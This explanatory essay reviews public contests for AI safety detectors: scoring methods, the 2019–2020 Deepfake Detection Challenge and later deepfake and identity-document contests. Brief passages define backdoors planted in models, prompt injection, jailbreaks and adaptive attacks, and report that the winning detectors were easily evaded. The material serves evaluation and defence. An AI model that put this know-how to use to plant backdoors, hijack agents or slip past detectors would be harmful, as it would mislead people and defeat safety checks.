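# What prize challenges for safety detectors have delivered

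## What a detector contest is and how it scores entries

A detector contest is a public competition to build a detector, a program that labels an input or a whole AI model as safe or unsafe. A detector might label a video as real or fake, or a neural network as clean or tampered with. The sponsor sets the problem, a deadline and a scoring rule, then pays the teams whose programs score best on data they have never seen. Since 2017 companies, governments and foundations have run such contests on face-swapped video, hidden behaviour planted in AI models and images altered to fool a classifier. A looser version of the format invites the public to attack language models and the filters around them.

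### What the sponsor buys

According to *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, an agency that awards a grant or contract picks one organisation in advance and pays it as the work proceeds, while an agency that runs a prize competition pays only the winner or winners, for finished work. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), an economics paper, similarly models grants as a cut in the cost of research beforehand and prizes as a reward afterwards.

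Entrants bear the risk of failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) lists this among the advantages that White House offices claim for prizes, along with attracting people who have never held federal funding. It also reports that little information existed on how well prizes work, even after nearly 1,000 federal competitions since 2010, and that some experts see prizes as a complement to grants and contracts rather than a replacement.

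The sponsor of a detector contest pays for more than success, because it also has to build the test. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that for the 2019–2020 challenge, Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors and used more than 800 graphics processors to train 6,683 face-swapping models. That money buys an outside measurement. Researchers who choose their own data and metric tend to make their own method look better than it is, even without meaning to. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) discusses this bias as the "self-assessment trap".

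A benchmark can also provide an outside measurement, and at its simplest it needs a task, a metric and a way to authenticate the result. A contest adds a time limit. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) define an AI competition by its objective scoring function and by independent teams who work in parallel within a fixed period. They would treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online, which leaves a published benchmark with a short useful life. They did this work at Kaggle, a company that hosts contests, which is a reason for some caution about the "gold standard" in their title. Their point about time is still sound, because every team in a contest is tested on the hidden data at once, before it can leak into anyone's training.

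CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, defines a bug bounty as an offer of money to outside researchers for finding and reporting vulnerabilities in specific systems. This produces a list of flaws, but usually nobody counts the failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. A short list may mean that the system is strong or that the researchers lost interest.

### One entry, from training data to prize

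Each team in the DeepFake Detection Challenge began with 119,154 ten-second clips, each labeled real or fake. The team trained a detector on them and submitted it for scoring on the *public test set*, 4,000 other clips that Facebook had not released. Kaggle's public leaderboard showed the team's score and rank. The team could then change its detector, submit again and see whether its score improved.

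At the end, each team could enter two submissions. The organisers ran these on the *hidden test set*, 10,000 clips on which no team had seen a score, and allowed each program 90 hours on a single graphics processor. Only the score on those clips decided the ranking and the prizes. Other organisers call such a test set private, black-box or holdout data.

*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the host splits one test set in two, publishes scores on one part during the contest, and withholds scores on the other until the end. In many contests of this type, entrants download the test items without labels and submit a list of answers. In a *sequestered evaluation*, entrants submit code instead, and the organiser runs it on hidden data on its own machines. This costs more to run, but entrants cannot study the test items or label them by hand.

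*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises organisers to pick winners on a single final submission, scored on a fresh test set large enough for small error bars. With 10,000 test items, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most half a percentage point. With 1,000 items it can reach 1.6 points, which is often more than the gap between first and fifth place.

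### What the contests ask entrants to classify

In **deepfake detection** the item is a video, an image or a sound recording. Dolhansky's team counts a video as a deepfake if a deep neural network produced it and it contains a swapped face; other definitions are wider. An entry succeeds when it gives a high probability to the right label. The adversary is whoever makes the fakes. In the contest the organiser plays that part and finishes the fakes before any team submits an entry, so the test set can't include new methods tried against the winning detector, as a real forger's fakes could.

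**Trojan detection** checks an entire network for a trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The detector gets no example of the trigger. *TrojAI*, a programme description from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. For the main detection track of a 2022 contest, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, trained 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and asked entrants to identify which ones had them. The adversary is someone who supplies or tampers with a model. Here too the organiser usually plays that role, although one track of the contest let entrants build the trojans.

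Adversarial robustness contests include both attackers and defenders. An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the contest that Google Brain held in 2017, some teams submitted programs that alter images and others submitted classifiers meant to withstand them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the scoring. The organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack earned a point for each image that a defence misclassified, and a defence earned a point for each image it classified correctly. Averaging over all attacks makes a defence look stronger than it would be in practice, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. The organisers therefore also computed each defence's score against the most effective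 attack on it.

In **language-model red-teaming**, entrants attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They write prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, or they try *prompt injection*, which places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that it acts against its user or operator. The item to classify is now the model's response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) uses two classes, benign and jailbreak, where a jailbreak is a response in which the attack worked. Some contests target one named *safeguard*, a filter, classifier or rule that blocks harmful requests or outputs.

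The meaning of any result depends on how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the defended model completely, including its weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks that knowledge, and may or may not be allowed to send the model queries and see its outputs. An attacker who can't send queries may still succeed, because adversarial examples made against one model often fool another. Kurakin's team puts the share that carries over at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data. The 2017 contest was black-box and allowed no queries. Defences that clean up an image before classifying it can do well under those conditions, but have failed when the attacker knew about the cleaning step. A defence's score is therefore provisional until the defence has been tested with an *adaptive attack*, which is one designed against that particular defence.

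### Log loss, AUROC and attack success rate

Log loss grades probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that a detector gave to the correct label of item i, then over N items:

log loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a detector sees five clips.

| Clip | Truth | Detector's probability of "fake" | Probability given to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
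| 1 | fake | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 2 | fake | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 3 | real | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 4 | real | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 5 | fake | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The average is 1.018, which is worse than the 0.693 (−ln 0.5) a program would get by answering 0.5 every time, even though four of the five answers are on the right side of 0.5. The fifth clip contributes about 90% of the total. If the detector had given that clip a 0.4 probability of being fake, still on the wrong side, the average would have been 0.28. Entrants therefore have good reason to move their most confident answers closer to 0.5.

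Log loss is easier to read after undoing the logarithm. Since the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product,

exp(−log loss) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels. A score of 0.693 maps to 50%, and the five clips above map to 36%. The winning score in the 2020 deepfake contest, 0.428, maps to 65%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one:

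AUROC = (bad–good pairs in which the bad case scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all bad–good pairs)

The table has three fakes and two real clips, which make six fake-real pairs. Clips 1 and 2 outscore both real clips and clip 5 outscores neither, so the AUROC is four out of six, or 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector's log loss of 1.018, however, is worse than it would get by scoring every clip 0.5. If it had scored clip 5 at 0.09 instead of 0.01, its log loss would have dropped to 0.579 and its AUROC would not have changed.

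Neither number fixes an *operating point*, the threshold at which someone actually uses the detector and which sets its rates of missed cases and false alarms. For rare events this is the figure that counts. Dolhansky's team notes that fakes may make up less than one in a million videos in ordinary traffic. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos would raise some 10,000 false alarms for each fake in the stream. The team proposed a precision measure that weights false alarms by the rarity of fakes:

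weighted precision = TP ÷ (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes caught, FP is the number of false alarms, and α is the ratio of real to fake videos in ordinary traffic divided by the same ratio in the test set. The organisers still ranked entries by log loss, because the weighted figure was very small and somewhat noisy, and they only needed to put the entries in order.

Attack success rate looks like the simplest of the measures:

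attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An "attempt" can mean a single try or a goal pursued over many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals met, such as obtaining one particular forbidden answer, however many tries each goal took. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In one published comparison that they criticise, an attack had 392 tries at each goal. If each try had worked only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success would still have been 98%, so either figure could accurately be reported for the same system.

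The judge that decides what counts as success adds its own error. If the true success rate is a, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the reported rate will be, on average, t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 46% for the system where the judge more often misses successes and 60% for the one where it more often passes failures.

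### Why a good public score may not last

Scores often fall between the public and the hidden test set, for two quite different reasons. *Adaptive overfitting* means fitting an entry to a test set by submitting repeatedly and reading the scores. *Distribution shift* is a difference in kind between the data a detector was built on and the data it meets later. Consider the accuracy of two invented detectors:

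| | Public test set | Fresh data of the same kind | Hidden data of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Detector B | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Detector A was never as good as its public score, while Detector B's public score was accurate but it was then tested on something new. The first and last columns alone don't show this difference, and contests often publish only those two. In the deepfake challenge, half of the hidden clips came from the internet rather than from Facebook's own filming, so a fall in the overall score could have come from inflated public scores or from the new kind of clip.

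Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far an entry can overfit without any skill. They took 12,000 yes-or-no labels, used 4,000 for the public leaderboard and submitted sets of random guesses. They kept the sets that scored above 50% and combined them by majority vote. Each kept set beats 50% by less than one percentage point on average, but combining them adds to the gain, and 400 random submissions are enough to lift public accuracy to about 57%. The combined entry stays at 50% on the other 8,000 labels because it contains no information about them. Real entrants seldom exploit the leaderboard so deliberately, and Sculley's team cites evidence that public rankings on Kaggle have predicted the final ones rather well.

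The two problems also need different fixes. An organiser can reduce overfitting by limiting the number of submissions, by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best (Blum and Hardt's proposal), or by awarding the prize based on fresh data. These measures don't help Detector B, which needs training data closer to what it will face. A sponsor may even want distribution shift in the hidden test, since the detector's users will encounter it.

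### Three questions to ask of any contest

A contest measures something true only if the hidden data is free of accidental clues, the score suits the intended use, and any attackers know as much as real ones would. Accidental clues are always a risk when the organiser makes the bad cases, as with deepfakes and trojans. Sculley and colleagues recall a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, in which the organisers had computed the planted signals at a lower numerical precision than the background. The rounding differences were enough to identify the planted signals.

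A contest can measure accurately and yield no new method, for instance if the winner has averaged a dozen familiar models. Escalante and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Frank Hutter's complaint that, among skilled teams, the one with the most manpower and engineering drive often wins, and that it is often unclear why one entry beats another. Judging fairly whether a contest produced a better method requires a strong baseline from before the contest and some account of what the winner did differently.

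Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to decide early whether they want an answer to a scientific question or a model that is easy to put into production. A production model must be robust and explainable, and somebody has to monitor and maintain it. Log loss doesn't measure any of this, and organisers have normally awarded the prize before anyone needs to do that work.

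## The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020

Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019, together with Microsoft, academics from eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition concerned with how companies use AI. Deepfakes had come to public notice only two years earlier. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, did not yet consider them a big issue on the company's platforms. But he wanted to be prepared, and he was frustrated that researchers put so much more work into making fakes than into detecting them, Kahn reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (2020).

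### The money and the clips

The prizes totaled $1 million, half of it for first place. According to VentureBeat, Schroepfer told reporters that Facebook had put roughly $10 million into the project, and Amazon's cloud division added $1 million in computing credits. Entrants could keep their methods private, but the terms in Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) required anyone who wanted a prize to release their work as open source.

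The contest ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020. According to *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), published by Facebook (now Meta), 2,114 entrants submitted 35,109 models. The organisers spent April and May running the final entries on the hidden test set and named the winners on 12 June.

Facebook announced about 115,000 training videos, but Dolhansky and colleagues counted 119,154 in the dataset paper, 84% of them fakes. Most of the fakes were made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. For each pair of actors, the engineers trained one shared encoder and two decoders, one per actor. The encoder learned what the two faces had in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learned one person's features. Encoding the first actor's face and decoding it with the second actor's decoder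 produced the second actor's face in the first actor's pose. Training each pair took about a day on one graphics processor, so the team paired only people who looked alike.

None of the 486 people in the training clips appeared in either test set. The public test set of 4,000 clips showed 214 new people and included one face-swapping method that the training data lacked. The hidden set had 5,000 similar clips, showing another 260 people, and 5,000 real and fake videos from the internet. The organisers distorted about 79% of their own test clips with blur, noise, altered frame rates, or text and pictures laid over the image. They used some distortions only in the hidden set, including a dog mask and a flower crown like those in social media apps. The flower crown, which covers only part of the forehead, was the hardest overlay for the detectors, while the dog mask, which covers the nose and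 mouth, was among the easiest.

For one distortion, the organisers pasted the logos of deepfake YouTube channels onto real videos only, so that a detector that had learned from YouTube to associate those logos with fakes would wrongly label those videos as fake.

### How the winning detectors worked

Selim Seferbekov, a machine-learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won with a detector that analysed 32 still frames from each clip. It cut out the faces and passed each one to several copies of EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. It then combined the frame scores into one probability for the clip. *DeepFake Detection (DFDC) Solution by @selimsef*, his write-up of the entry, describes a rule for combining the scores that worked better than a plain average. If enough frames looked clearly fake, the program averaged only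 those, and if nearly all looked clearly real, it averaged only the clearly real ones. For one smaller model, the rule cut the log loss on the public leaderboard from 0.25 to 0.22.

Seferbekov also erased parts of the faces during training. A network trained only on whole faces may come to depend on one flaw, say around the mouth, and fail on fakes without it. If the mouth is sometimes missing, the network has to learn other signs as well. The second-placed team, WM, used a similar method, but its training procedure cropped or dropped whichever regions most influenced the network's answer. NtechLab, a Russian face-recognition company, came third. It blended fake frames with the real frames they came from and trained its networks to estimate the proportions of the blend.

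All five winning teams combined several networks. Eighteen Years Old, in fourth place, mixed frame-based and video-based models and tuned how it merged their scores to this dataset. The Medics, a team of doctors with no formal training in programming, came fifth. They relied mainly on networks that process many consecutive frames at once, hoping these would detect flaws in movement and work better on unfamiliar fakes. Their best single network scored 0.341 on the public leaderboard, and their full ensemble scored 0.253. The Medics seem not to have used EfficientNet in their final entry, although Meta wrote that every winner used it. *DFDC*, the team's account, lists EfficientNets among the models they tried and names a different network as their final choice.

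None of the top entries used digital forensics methods, such as checking for the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in an image. Meta suggested that either these methods don't help with deepfakes or the entrants didn't know them well, but the results don't show which is true. *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, describes how their team at IQT Labs combined video frames with the soundtrack and the frequency spectrum of the images. Each addition improved the team's score, but they finished well behind the winners, with a log loss of 0.56 on the hidden set. They thought the winners did well more because of how they altered their training images than because of which network they chose.

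The five winning detectors often made different errors. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran them on the 5,000 hidden clips that Facebook had made itself and later released. Any two of the top four shared between 41% and 53% of their errors. The Medics' detector shared only 22% to 27% of its errors with each of the others, probably because it alone was built mainly around movement. Combining detectors therefore improved accuracy. The best single one labelled 93.9% of the clips correctly, and a combination of four reached 96.2% on the quarter of the clips that the researchers had set aside for testing.

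### From the public leaderboard to the final ranking

Seferbekov had been fourth on the public leaderboard. The teams that finished second to fifth had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Meta described this as a significant change in the ranking, which is fair for the prize money, but 37th out of 2,114 is in the top 2%. Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across the whole field, teams with good public scores tended to have good hidden scores, and IQT Labs dropped only one place even though its log loss rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Many entries were weak, with about 40% of the final submissions doing worse than answering 0.5 for every clip.

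The table shows the public ranks and the log losses that Dolhansky and colleagues published for each half of the hidden set. The last column shows the share of correct labels in the re-run by Trabelsi and colleagues, which covers only Facebook's own clips.

| Team | Public rank | Log loss, whole hidden set | Log loss, Facebook's clips | Log loss, internet clips | Correct labels, Facebook's clips |
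|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 | 92.7% |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 | 93.4% |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 | 93.9% |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 | 92.6% |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 | 90.9% |

Seferbekov won on the internet clips but came fourth of the five teams on Facebook's own clips. His overall lead over WM was less than 0.0005, which is far too small to show that his detector was better, since WM was ahead by 0.02 on one half of the data and behind by 0.02 on the other. All five teams did badly on the internet clips, where NtechLab, the best team on Facebook's clips, scored slightly worse than a constant answer of 0.5 would have.

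### What 82.56% and 65.18% measure

The contest is best known for two other figures that Facebook announced, 82.56% accuracy for the best model on the public test set and 65.18% for the winner on the hidden one. These figures belong to different models, because the winner ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The press often confused them. Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* attributed both to Seferbekov, while Engadget wrote that competitors "averaged" just over 82% on the public data. Schroepfer added to the confusion by telling reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy".

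It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The results post now calls them "accuracy", but Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls the same two figures "average precision", a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real videos. The post probably used that term at first, since several news reports from that week repeat it. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* complained that it was unclear how to interpret some of the main results.

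Most readers took 65.18% to mean that the winner labelled about two thirds of the videos correctly. But the figure appears to be the winner's log loss in another form. His exact score was 0.42798, and

exp(−0.42798) = 0.6518

which matches the published percentage to the last digit. That is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the correct labels, not a count of how many labels were right. Facebook has not described the figure this way, so the reading is an inference, but there are several ways to check it.

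If 82.56% came from the same formula, the best public log loss was −ln(0.8256), or about 0.192. The scores entrants reported make this figure plausible but don't confirm it. The Medics were 17th with 0.253, and Seferbekov, in fourth place, had got one model down to 0.22 before combining several.

The two labels that Facebook used fit much less well. If 65.18% was the share of all 10,000 clips classified correctly, the winner would have had to get only about 38% right on the internet half, because it got 92.68% right on Facebook's half in the re-run by Trabelsi and colleagues. That is much worse than tossing a coin, yet Dolhansky and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.734 for the best models on the internet clips, and the winner had the lowest log loss there of the five. They also report a best average precision of 0.753 on those clips. The same models did better still on Facebook's clips, so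 at least one of them should have had an average precision above 70% on the whole set, but Facebook announced that nobody had reached 70%.

No one seems to have published the winner's accuracy on the whole hidden set. A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 can usually label about two thirds of a balanced set correctly at its best threshold. If the winner did that on the internet clips, a rough estimate of its overall accuracy is 80%, or less if its threshold was badly placed.

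The two measures can differ widely. In another test, Trabelsi and colleagues ran the winner on 2,000 videos from an older research collection. It labelled 75.24% of them correctly with a log loss of 0.680, which converts to only 51% under the formula above. A few confident mistakes can cause such a gap. The researchers still repeated in their abstract that the best method had 82% accuracy on the contest's data and 65% on videos from the internet, although their own re-run had put it at 93% on Facebook's clips.

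By the same formula, the winner's log loss converts to 82.0% on Facebook's hidden clips, almost the same as the best public score, and 51.7% on the internet clips. So the drop from 82.56% to 65.18% comes almost entirely from the internet clips. The Medics' unconverted scores show the same pattern. Their log loss was 0.253 on the public test set, 0.216 on Facebook's hidden clips and 0.662 on the internet clips. If they had merely fitted their entry to the leaderboard, their score should have worsened on Facebook's hidden clips, but it improved. The comparison isn't perfect, since those clips left out one of the face-swapping methods in the public set and added new distortions, but it is good evidence that the drop came from distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting.

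Precision, the share of flagged videos that really are fake, is more useful than any of these numbers to someone who wants to find fakes on a real platform. When Dolhansky and colleagues set the winning model's threshold so high that it caught only 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. When they lowered the threshold until it caught 90%, precision fell to 54%. If half of the internet clips were fakes, as in the hidden set as a whole, the model was then wrongly flagging about 77% of the real ones, too many for a platform to tolerate.

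### The team that lost first place

Seferbekov's entry became the winner when Facebook announced the results and removed the top two teams in the preliminary standings. Facebook judged that they had used outside data the rules did not allow. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) quotes the company's notice and the reply from the original first-place team, All Faces Are Real.

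Entrants could use outside data if it was free to everyone in the contest and they posted a link to it on the contest forum before the deadline. All Faces Are Real had used a public collection of faces from the photo site Flickr and another it had made from YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen a licence that allows commercial reuse. The team said Facebook accepted that it had met the rule on outside data, but found it in breach of a separate rule on the documents that winners must supply. Facebook asked for permission from the people in the videos, but the team had none and had no way to identify them.

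Facebook had some reason to be strict, because it had paid its own actors for their consent, and a licence from the person who uploads a video doesn't show that the people in it agreed to this use. Its handling of the rule is harder to defend. Seferbekov had asked on the forum how the organisers would check outside data, and his question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. The requirement also applied only to winning teams. IQT Labs had trained on small versions of the same Flickr pictures and kept its place in the ranking.

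All Faces Are Real is still seventh on the final leaderboard, with a log loss of 0.4453, which is probably the score of its other final submission. Several well-known Kaggle competitors protested, and the team wrote that the affair had damaged trust between competitors and Kaggle.

### Attempts to fool the winners

The contest had no opponent trying to defeat a particular detector, so Facebook tested this separately. Before the winning code became public, it had teams at Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich try to trick the winning models. According to Meta, all three presented ways to make the detectors miss fakes or raise false alarms. Three of the contest's organisers then worked on a more detailed study, *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020), which found that an attacker could easily get past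 the winning detectors without complete knowledge of them.

The winners still released their code. Schroepfer thought that a freely available detector that worked reasonably well was, at that stage, probably more important than the risk from such attacks, because nine months earlier no good one had been available to download. Facebook was more careful with its own platforms, where it already had a detector. Schroepfer told reporters that Facebook's engineers would borrow ideas from Seferbekov but not run his software, partly so that people could not work out how to trick the system.

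### Detectors against human viewers

A low score means less if people can't do any better. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, chose 60 fakes and 60 real videos from the contest's data, sorted the fakes into five groups by how obvious they looked, and showed the videos to 60 people at their research institute. They compared the answers with those of two detectors that were not contest entries and had been trained on other datasets. The viewers did better overall, with an AUROC of 87%, but recognised only 24.5% of the most convincing fakes. The detectors had most trouble with fakes that people found easy. Because the researchers picked the videos by eye, this difference in the kind of mistake is more informative than the exact percentages, which are a poor guide to deepfakes in general.

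In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) compared a leading detector from the contest with a much larger group of people, 15,016 across two online studies. They too found that people and the detector made different kinds of mistakes, though here the two were about equally accurate. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises their results as 66% for people alone, 65% for the detector and 73% for people who could revise their answer after seeing the detector's. The 65% looks very much like the contest's 65.18%. If it came from there, it can't be compared with the human figures, because unlike them it isn't a percentage of correct answers.

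The benefit of seeing the detector's answer doesn't depend on that figure, but people often became less accurate when the detector was wrong, according to the journal version of the study (2022). Some of the videos showed well-known politicians, and *Is this real?*, a later comparison of people and machines, notes that familiarity with the faces may have affected the result.

People in both experiments knew they were looking for fakes. Viewers in the survey behind *Diverse Misinformation* had not been warned, and they were right only 51% of the time. Newer fakes are harder to spot even with a warning, and volunteers in *DF26* (2026) recognised just 52.6% of them.

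## Deepfake contests since 2020 and tests on deepfakes from the internet

The winners of the 2020 contest did well on fakes that Facebook had made but badly on clips from the internet. Organisers have since tried to make their tests more like real use. They have added many more kinds of forgery, damaged files the way sharing does, taken the hidden test data from a different source than the training data, and in one case released no data. The winning entries usually beat the organisers' baselines by a wide margin, but they still miss many fakes of kinds they were not trained on, especially when the user can accept only a few false alarms.

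### More kinds of fake

Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, ran the Inclusion 2024 challenge with universities and other partners. The prize pool was one million yuan, about $137,000, according to a sponsored post on Biometric Update, *Deepfake competition results announced*. The organisers' main change was to use a wider variety of forgeries. *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 150 types, including 81 ways to fake an image and over 100 combinations of video and audio methods.

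About 1,500 teams took part. For two months they could train only on the supplied data, though they could start from standard pre-trained networks. They then had eight days to test their detectors on a public test set, with two submissions a day. This set included forgery types missing from the training data. The 20 best teams in each track handed in their code, and the organisers ran it on a hidden test set. The score on the hidden set counted for 60% of the final mark, the score on the public set for 20% and the team's technical report for 20%.

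JTGroup, which won the image track, tried to train its detector to handle unfamiliar fakes. If the same kinds of forgery appear in the training and validation data, a detector can score well just by recognising them. The team therefore grouped similar images into 20 clusters and used the clusters to divide the data, so that each network's validation images were less like the ones it had trained on. A standard network, EfficientNet-B4, had an AUROC of 0.994 on the official validation data but only 0.930 on the public test set. The same network trained with JTGroup's method reached 0.948, and the full entry, which averaged seven networks, reached 0.981.

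The operating point matters more to an identity-checking service, which can't wrongly reject a tenth of its millions of customers. Zhang and colleagues think such a service must keep false alarms to one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. They published results for the top audio-video entries at much looser settings, counting only fakes of types that the training data lacked:

| Team | Fakes caught at 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 2% | At 1% |
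|---|---|---|---|---|
| chuxiliyixiaosa (1st) | 53.4% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 15.5% |
| ShuKing (2nd) | 41.3% | 34.3% | 27.2% | 22.8% |
| The Illusion Hunters (3rd) | 16.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the winner missed more than four fifths of these fakes. ShuKing did better at the two strictest settings, so a contest scored at a strict setting might have had a different winner. The Illusion Hunters analysed only the soundtrack, using a simple classifier that predates deep learning, so they could not have detected a fake face with a genuine voice. Their third place suggests that many of the contest's fakes had obvious flaws in the sound.

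The SAFE challenge of 2025 tested detectors on video that AI had generated from scratch. In *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues describe a strict form of sequestered evaluation, in which entrants never received any of the contest's videos. They saw only their scores on a public portion, broken down by unnamed source. The public portion covered six video generators, and the final test added seven more. For ten of the 13 generators, the organisers supplied the same 100 starting images and descriptions, all taken from real videos, so that a detector could not tell real from fake by subject matter.

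Twelve teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days. The best reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.74 for the baseline, an older detector. The top five teams averaged 0.94 on the six public generators and 0.84 on the seven withheld ones. None of the detectors was usable at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

Trapeznikov and colleagues found that detectors transferred surprisingly well to new generators. They concluded that a detector's architecture and training matter as much as the range of generators it has learned from, because a team called DASH did well after training on just one. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. DASH's score fell from 0.95 on the public generators to 0.81 on the withheld ones, while the score of ISPL-Realynx, which had trained on more than 45 generators, fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The teams differed in other ways too, but these results suggest that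 training on many generators helped a good deal.

### Invented identity cards and real ones

Banks and other online services often ask new customers for a picture of an identity document. Real documents are too private to give to contestants, so the organisers of the DeepID challenge, held at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, made 362 "fantasy" cards in the style of 13 countries, with made-up personal details and real faces from public datasets (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*). The organisers printed the cards, photographed or scanned them, and then forged copies by swapping the faces or rewriting the text with AI tools.

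Entrants trained on some of these cards and submitted programs, which the organisers ran on a computer with no network connection. One test set contained other fantasy cards, including new designs and forgery methods. A second, private set contained 20,000 images of real identity documents, genuine and forged, from the verification company PXL Vision. The organisers ranked the programs by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. The private set counted for 70% of the ranking and the fantasy cards for 30%.

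Only six of the 26 teams beat the baseline, an existing forgery detector called TruFor. The table shows four of them.

| Team | F1, fantasy cards | F1, real documents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight was almost perfect on the fantasy cards and won the contest, but came third on real documents, where UAM-Biometrics was best. The winner therefore depended on how the organisers weighted the two sets. Incode would have won if the fantasy cards had counted for a fifth of the score, and UAM-Biometrics would have won if they had counted for a tenth. A bank choosing a detector would have little reason to count the fantasy cards.

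The scores also depended on a fixed threshold. Entrants gave each document a number between 0 and 1, and the organisers used 0.5 to separate genuine from forged. Korshunov and colleagues note that every method except Sunlight's needed a threshold other than 0.5 to do well on the fantasy cards, so UAM-Biometrics's low score there doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at telling genuine cards from forged ones. Incode did comparatively well on the real identity documents, possibly because the company has about 100,000 identity-document images of its own.

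The Sunlight team noticed that the genuine images in the training data had a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the forged ones 75, an accidental clue to which were forged. The team varied the compression during training, which should have made the clue less useful.

The hardest forgeries changed only one name or date on a real document. To make them, the organisers trained a text-editing model on real documents and blended its output into the surrounding image. No entry did better than chance on these.

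A second DeepID track asked entrants to mark the altered pixels, and they again failed on small changes to text. Other organisers have also asked for more than a verdict. *1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (Cai, Dhall and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to find short fake segments inside otherwise real videos. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) required two written explanations for each image, one for technical users and one for everyone else. The explanations could help a person check a verdict, but they make scoring harder because the organisers have to grade them too.

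### Damaged pictures and videos

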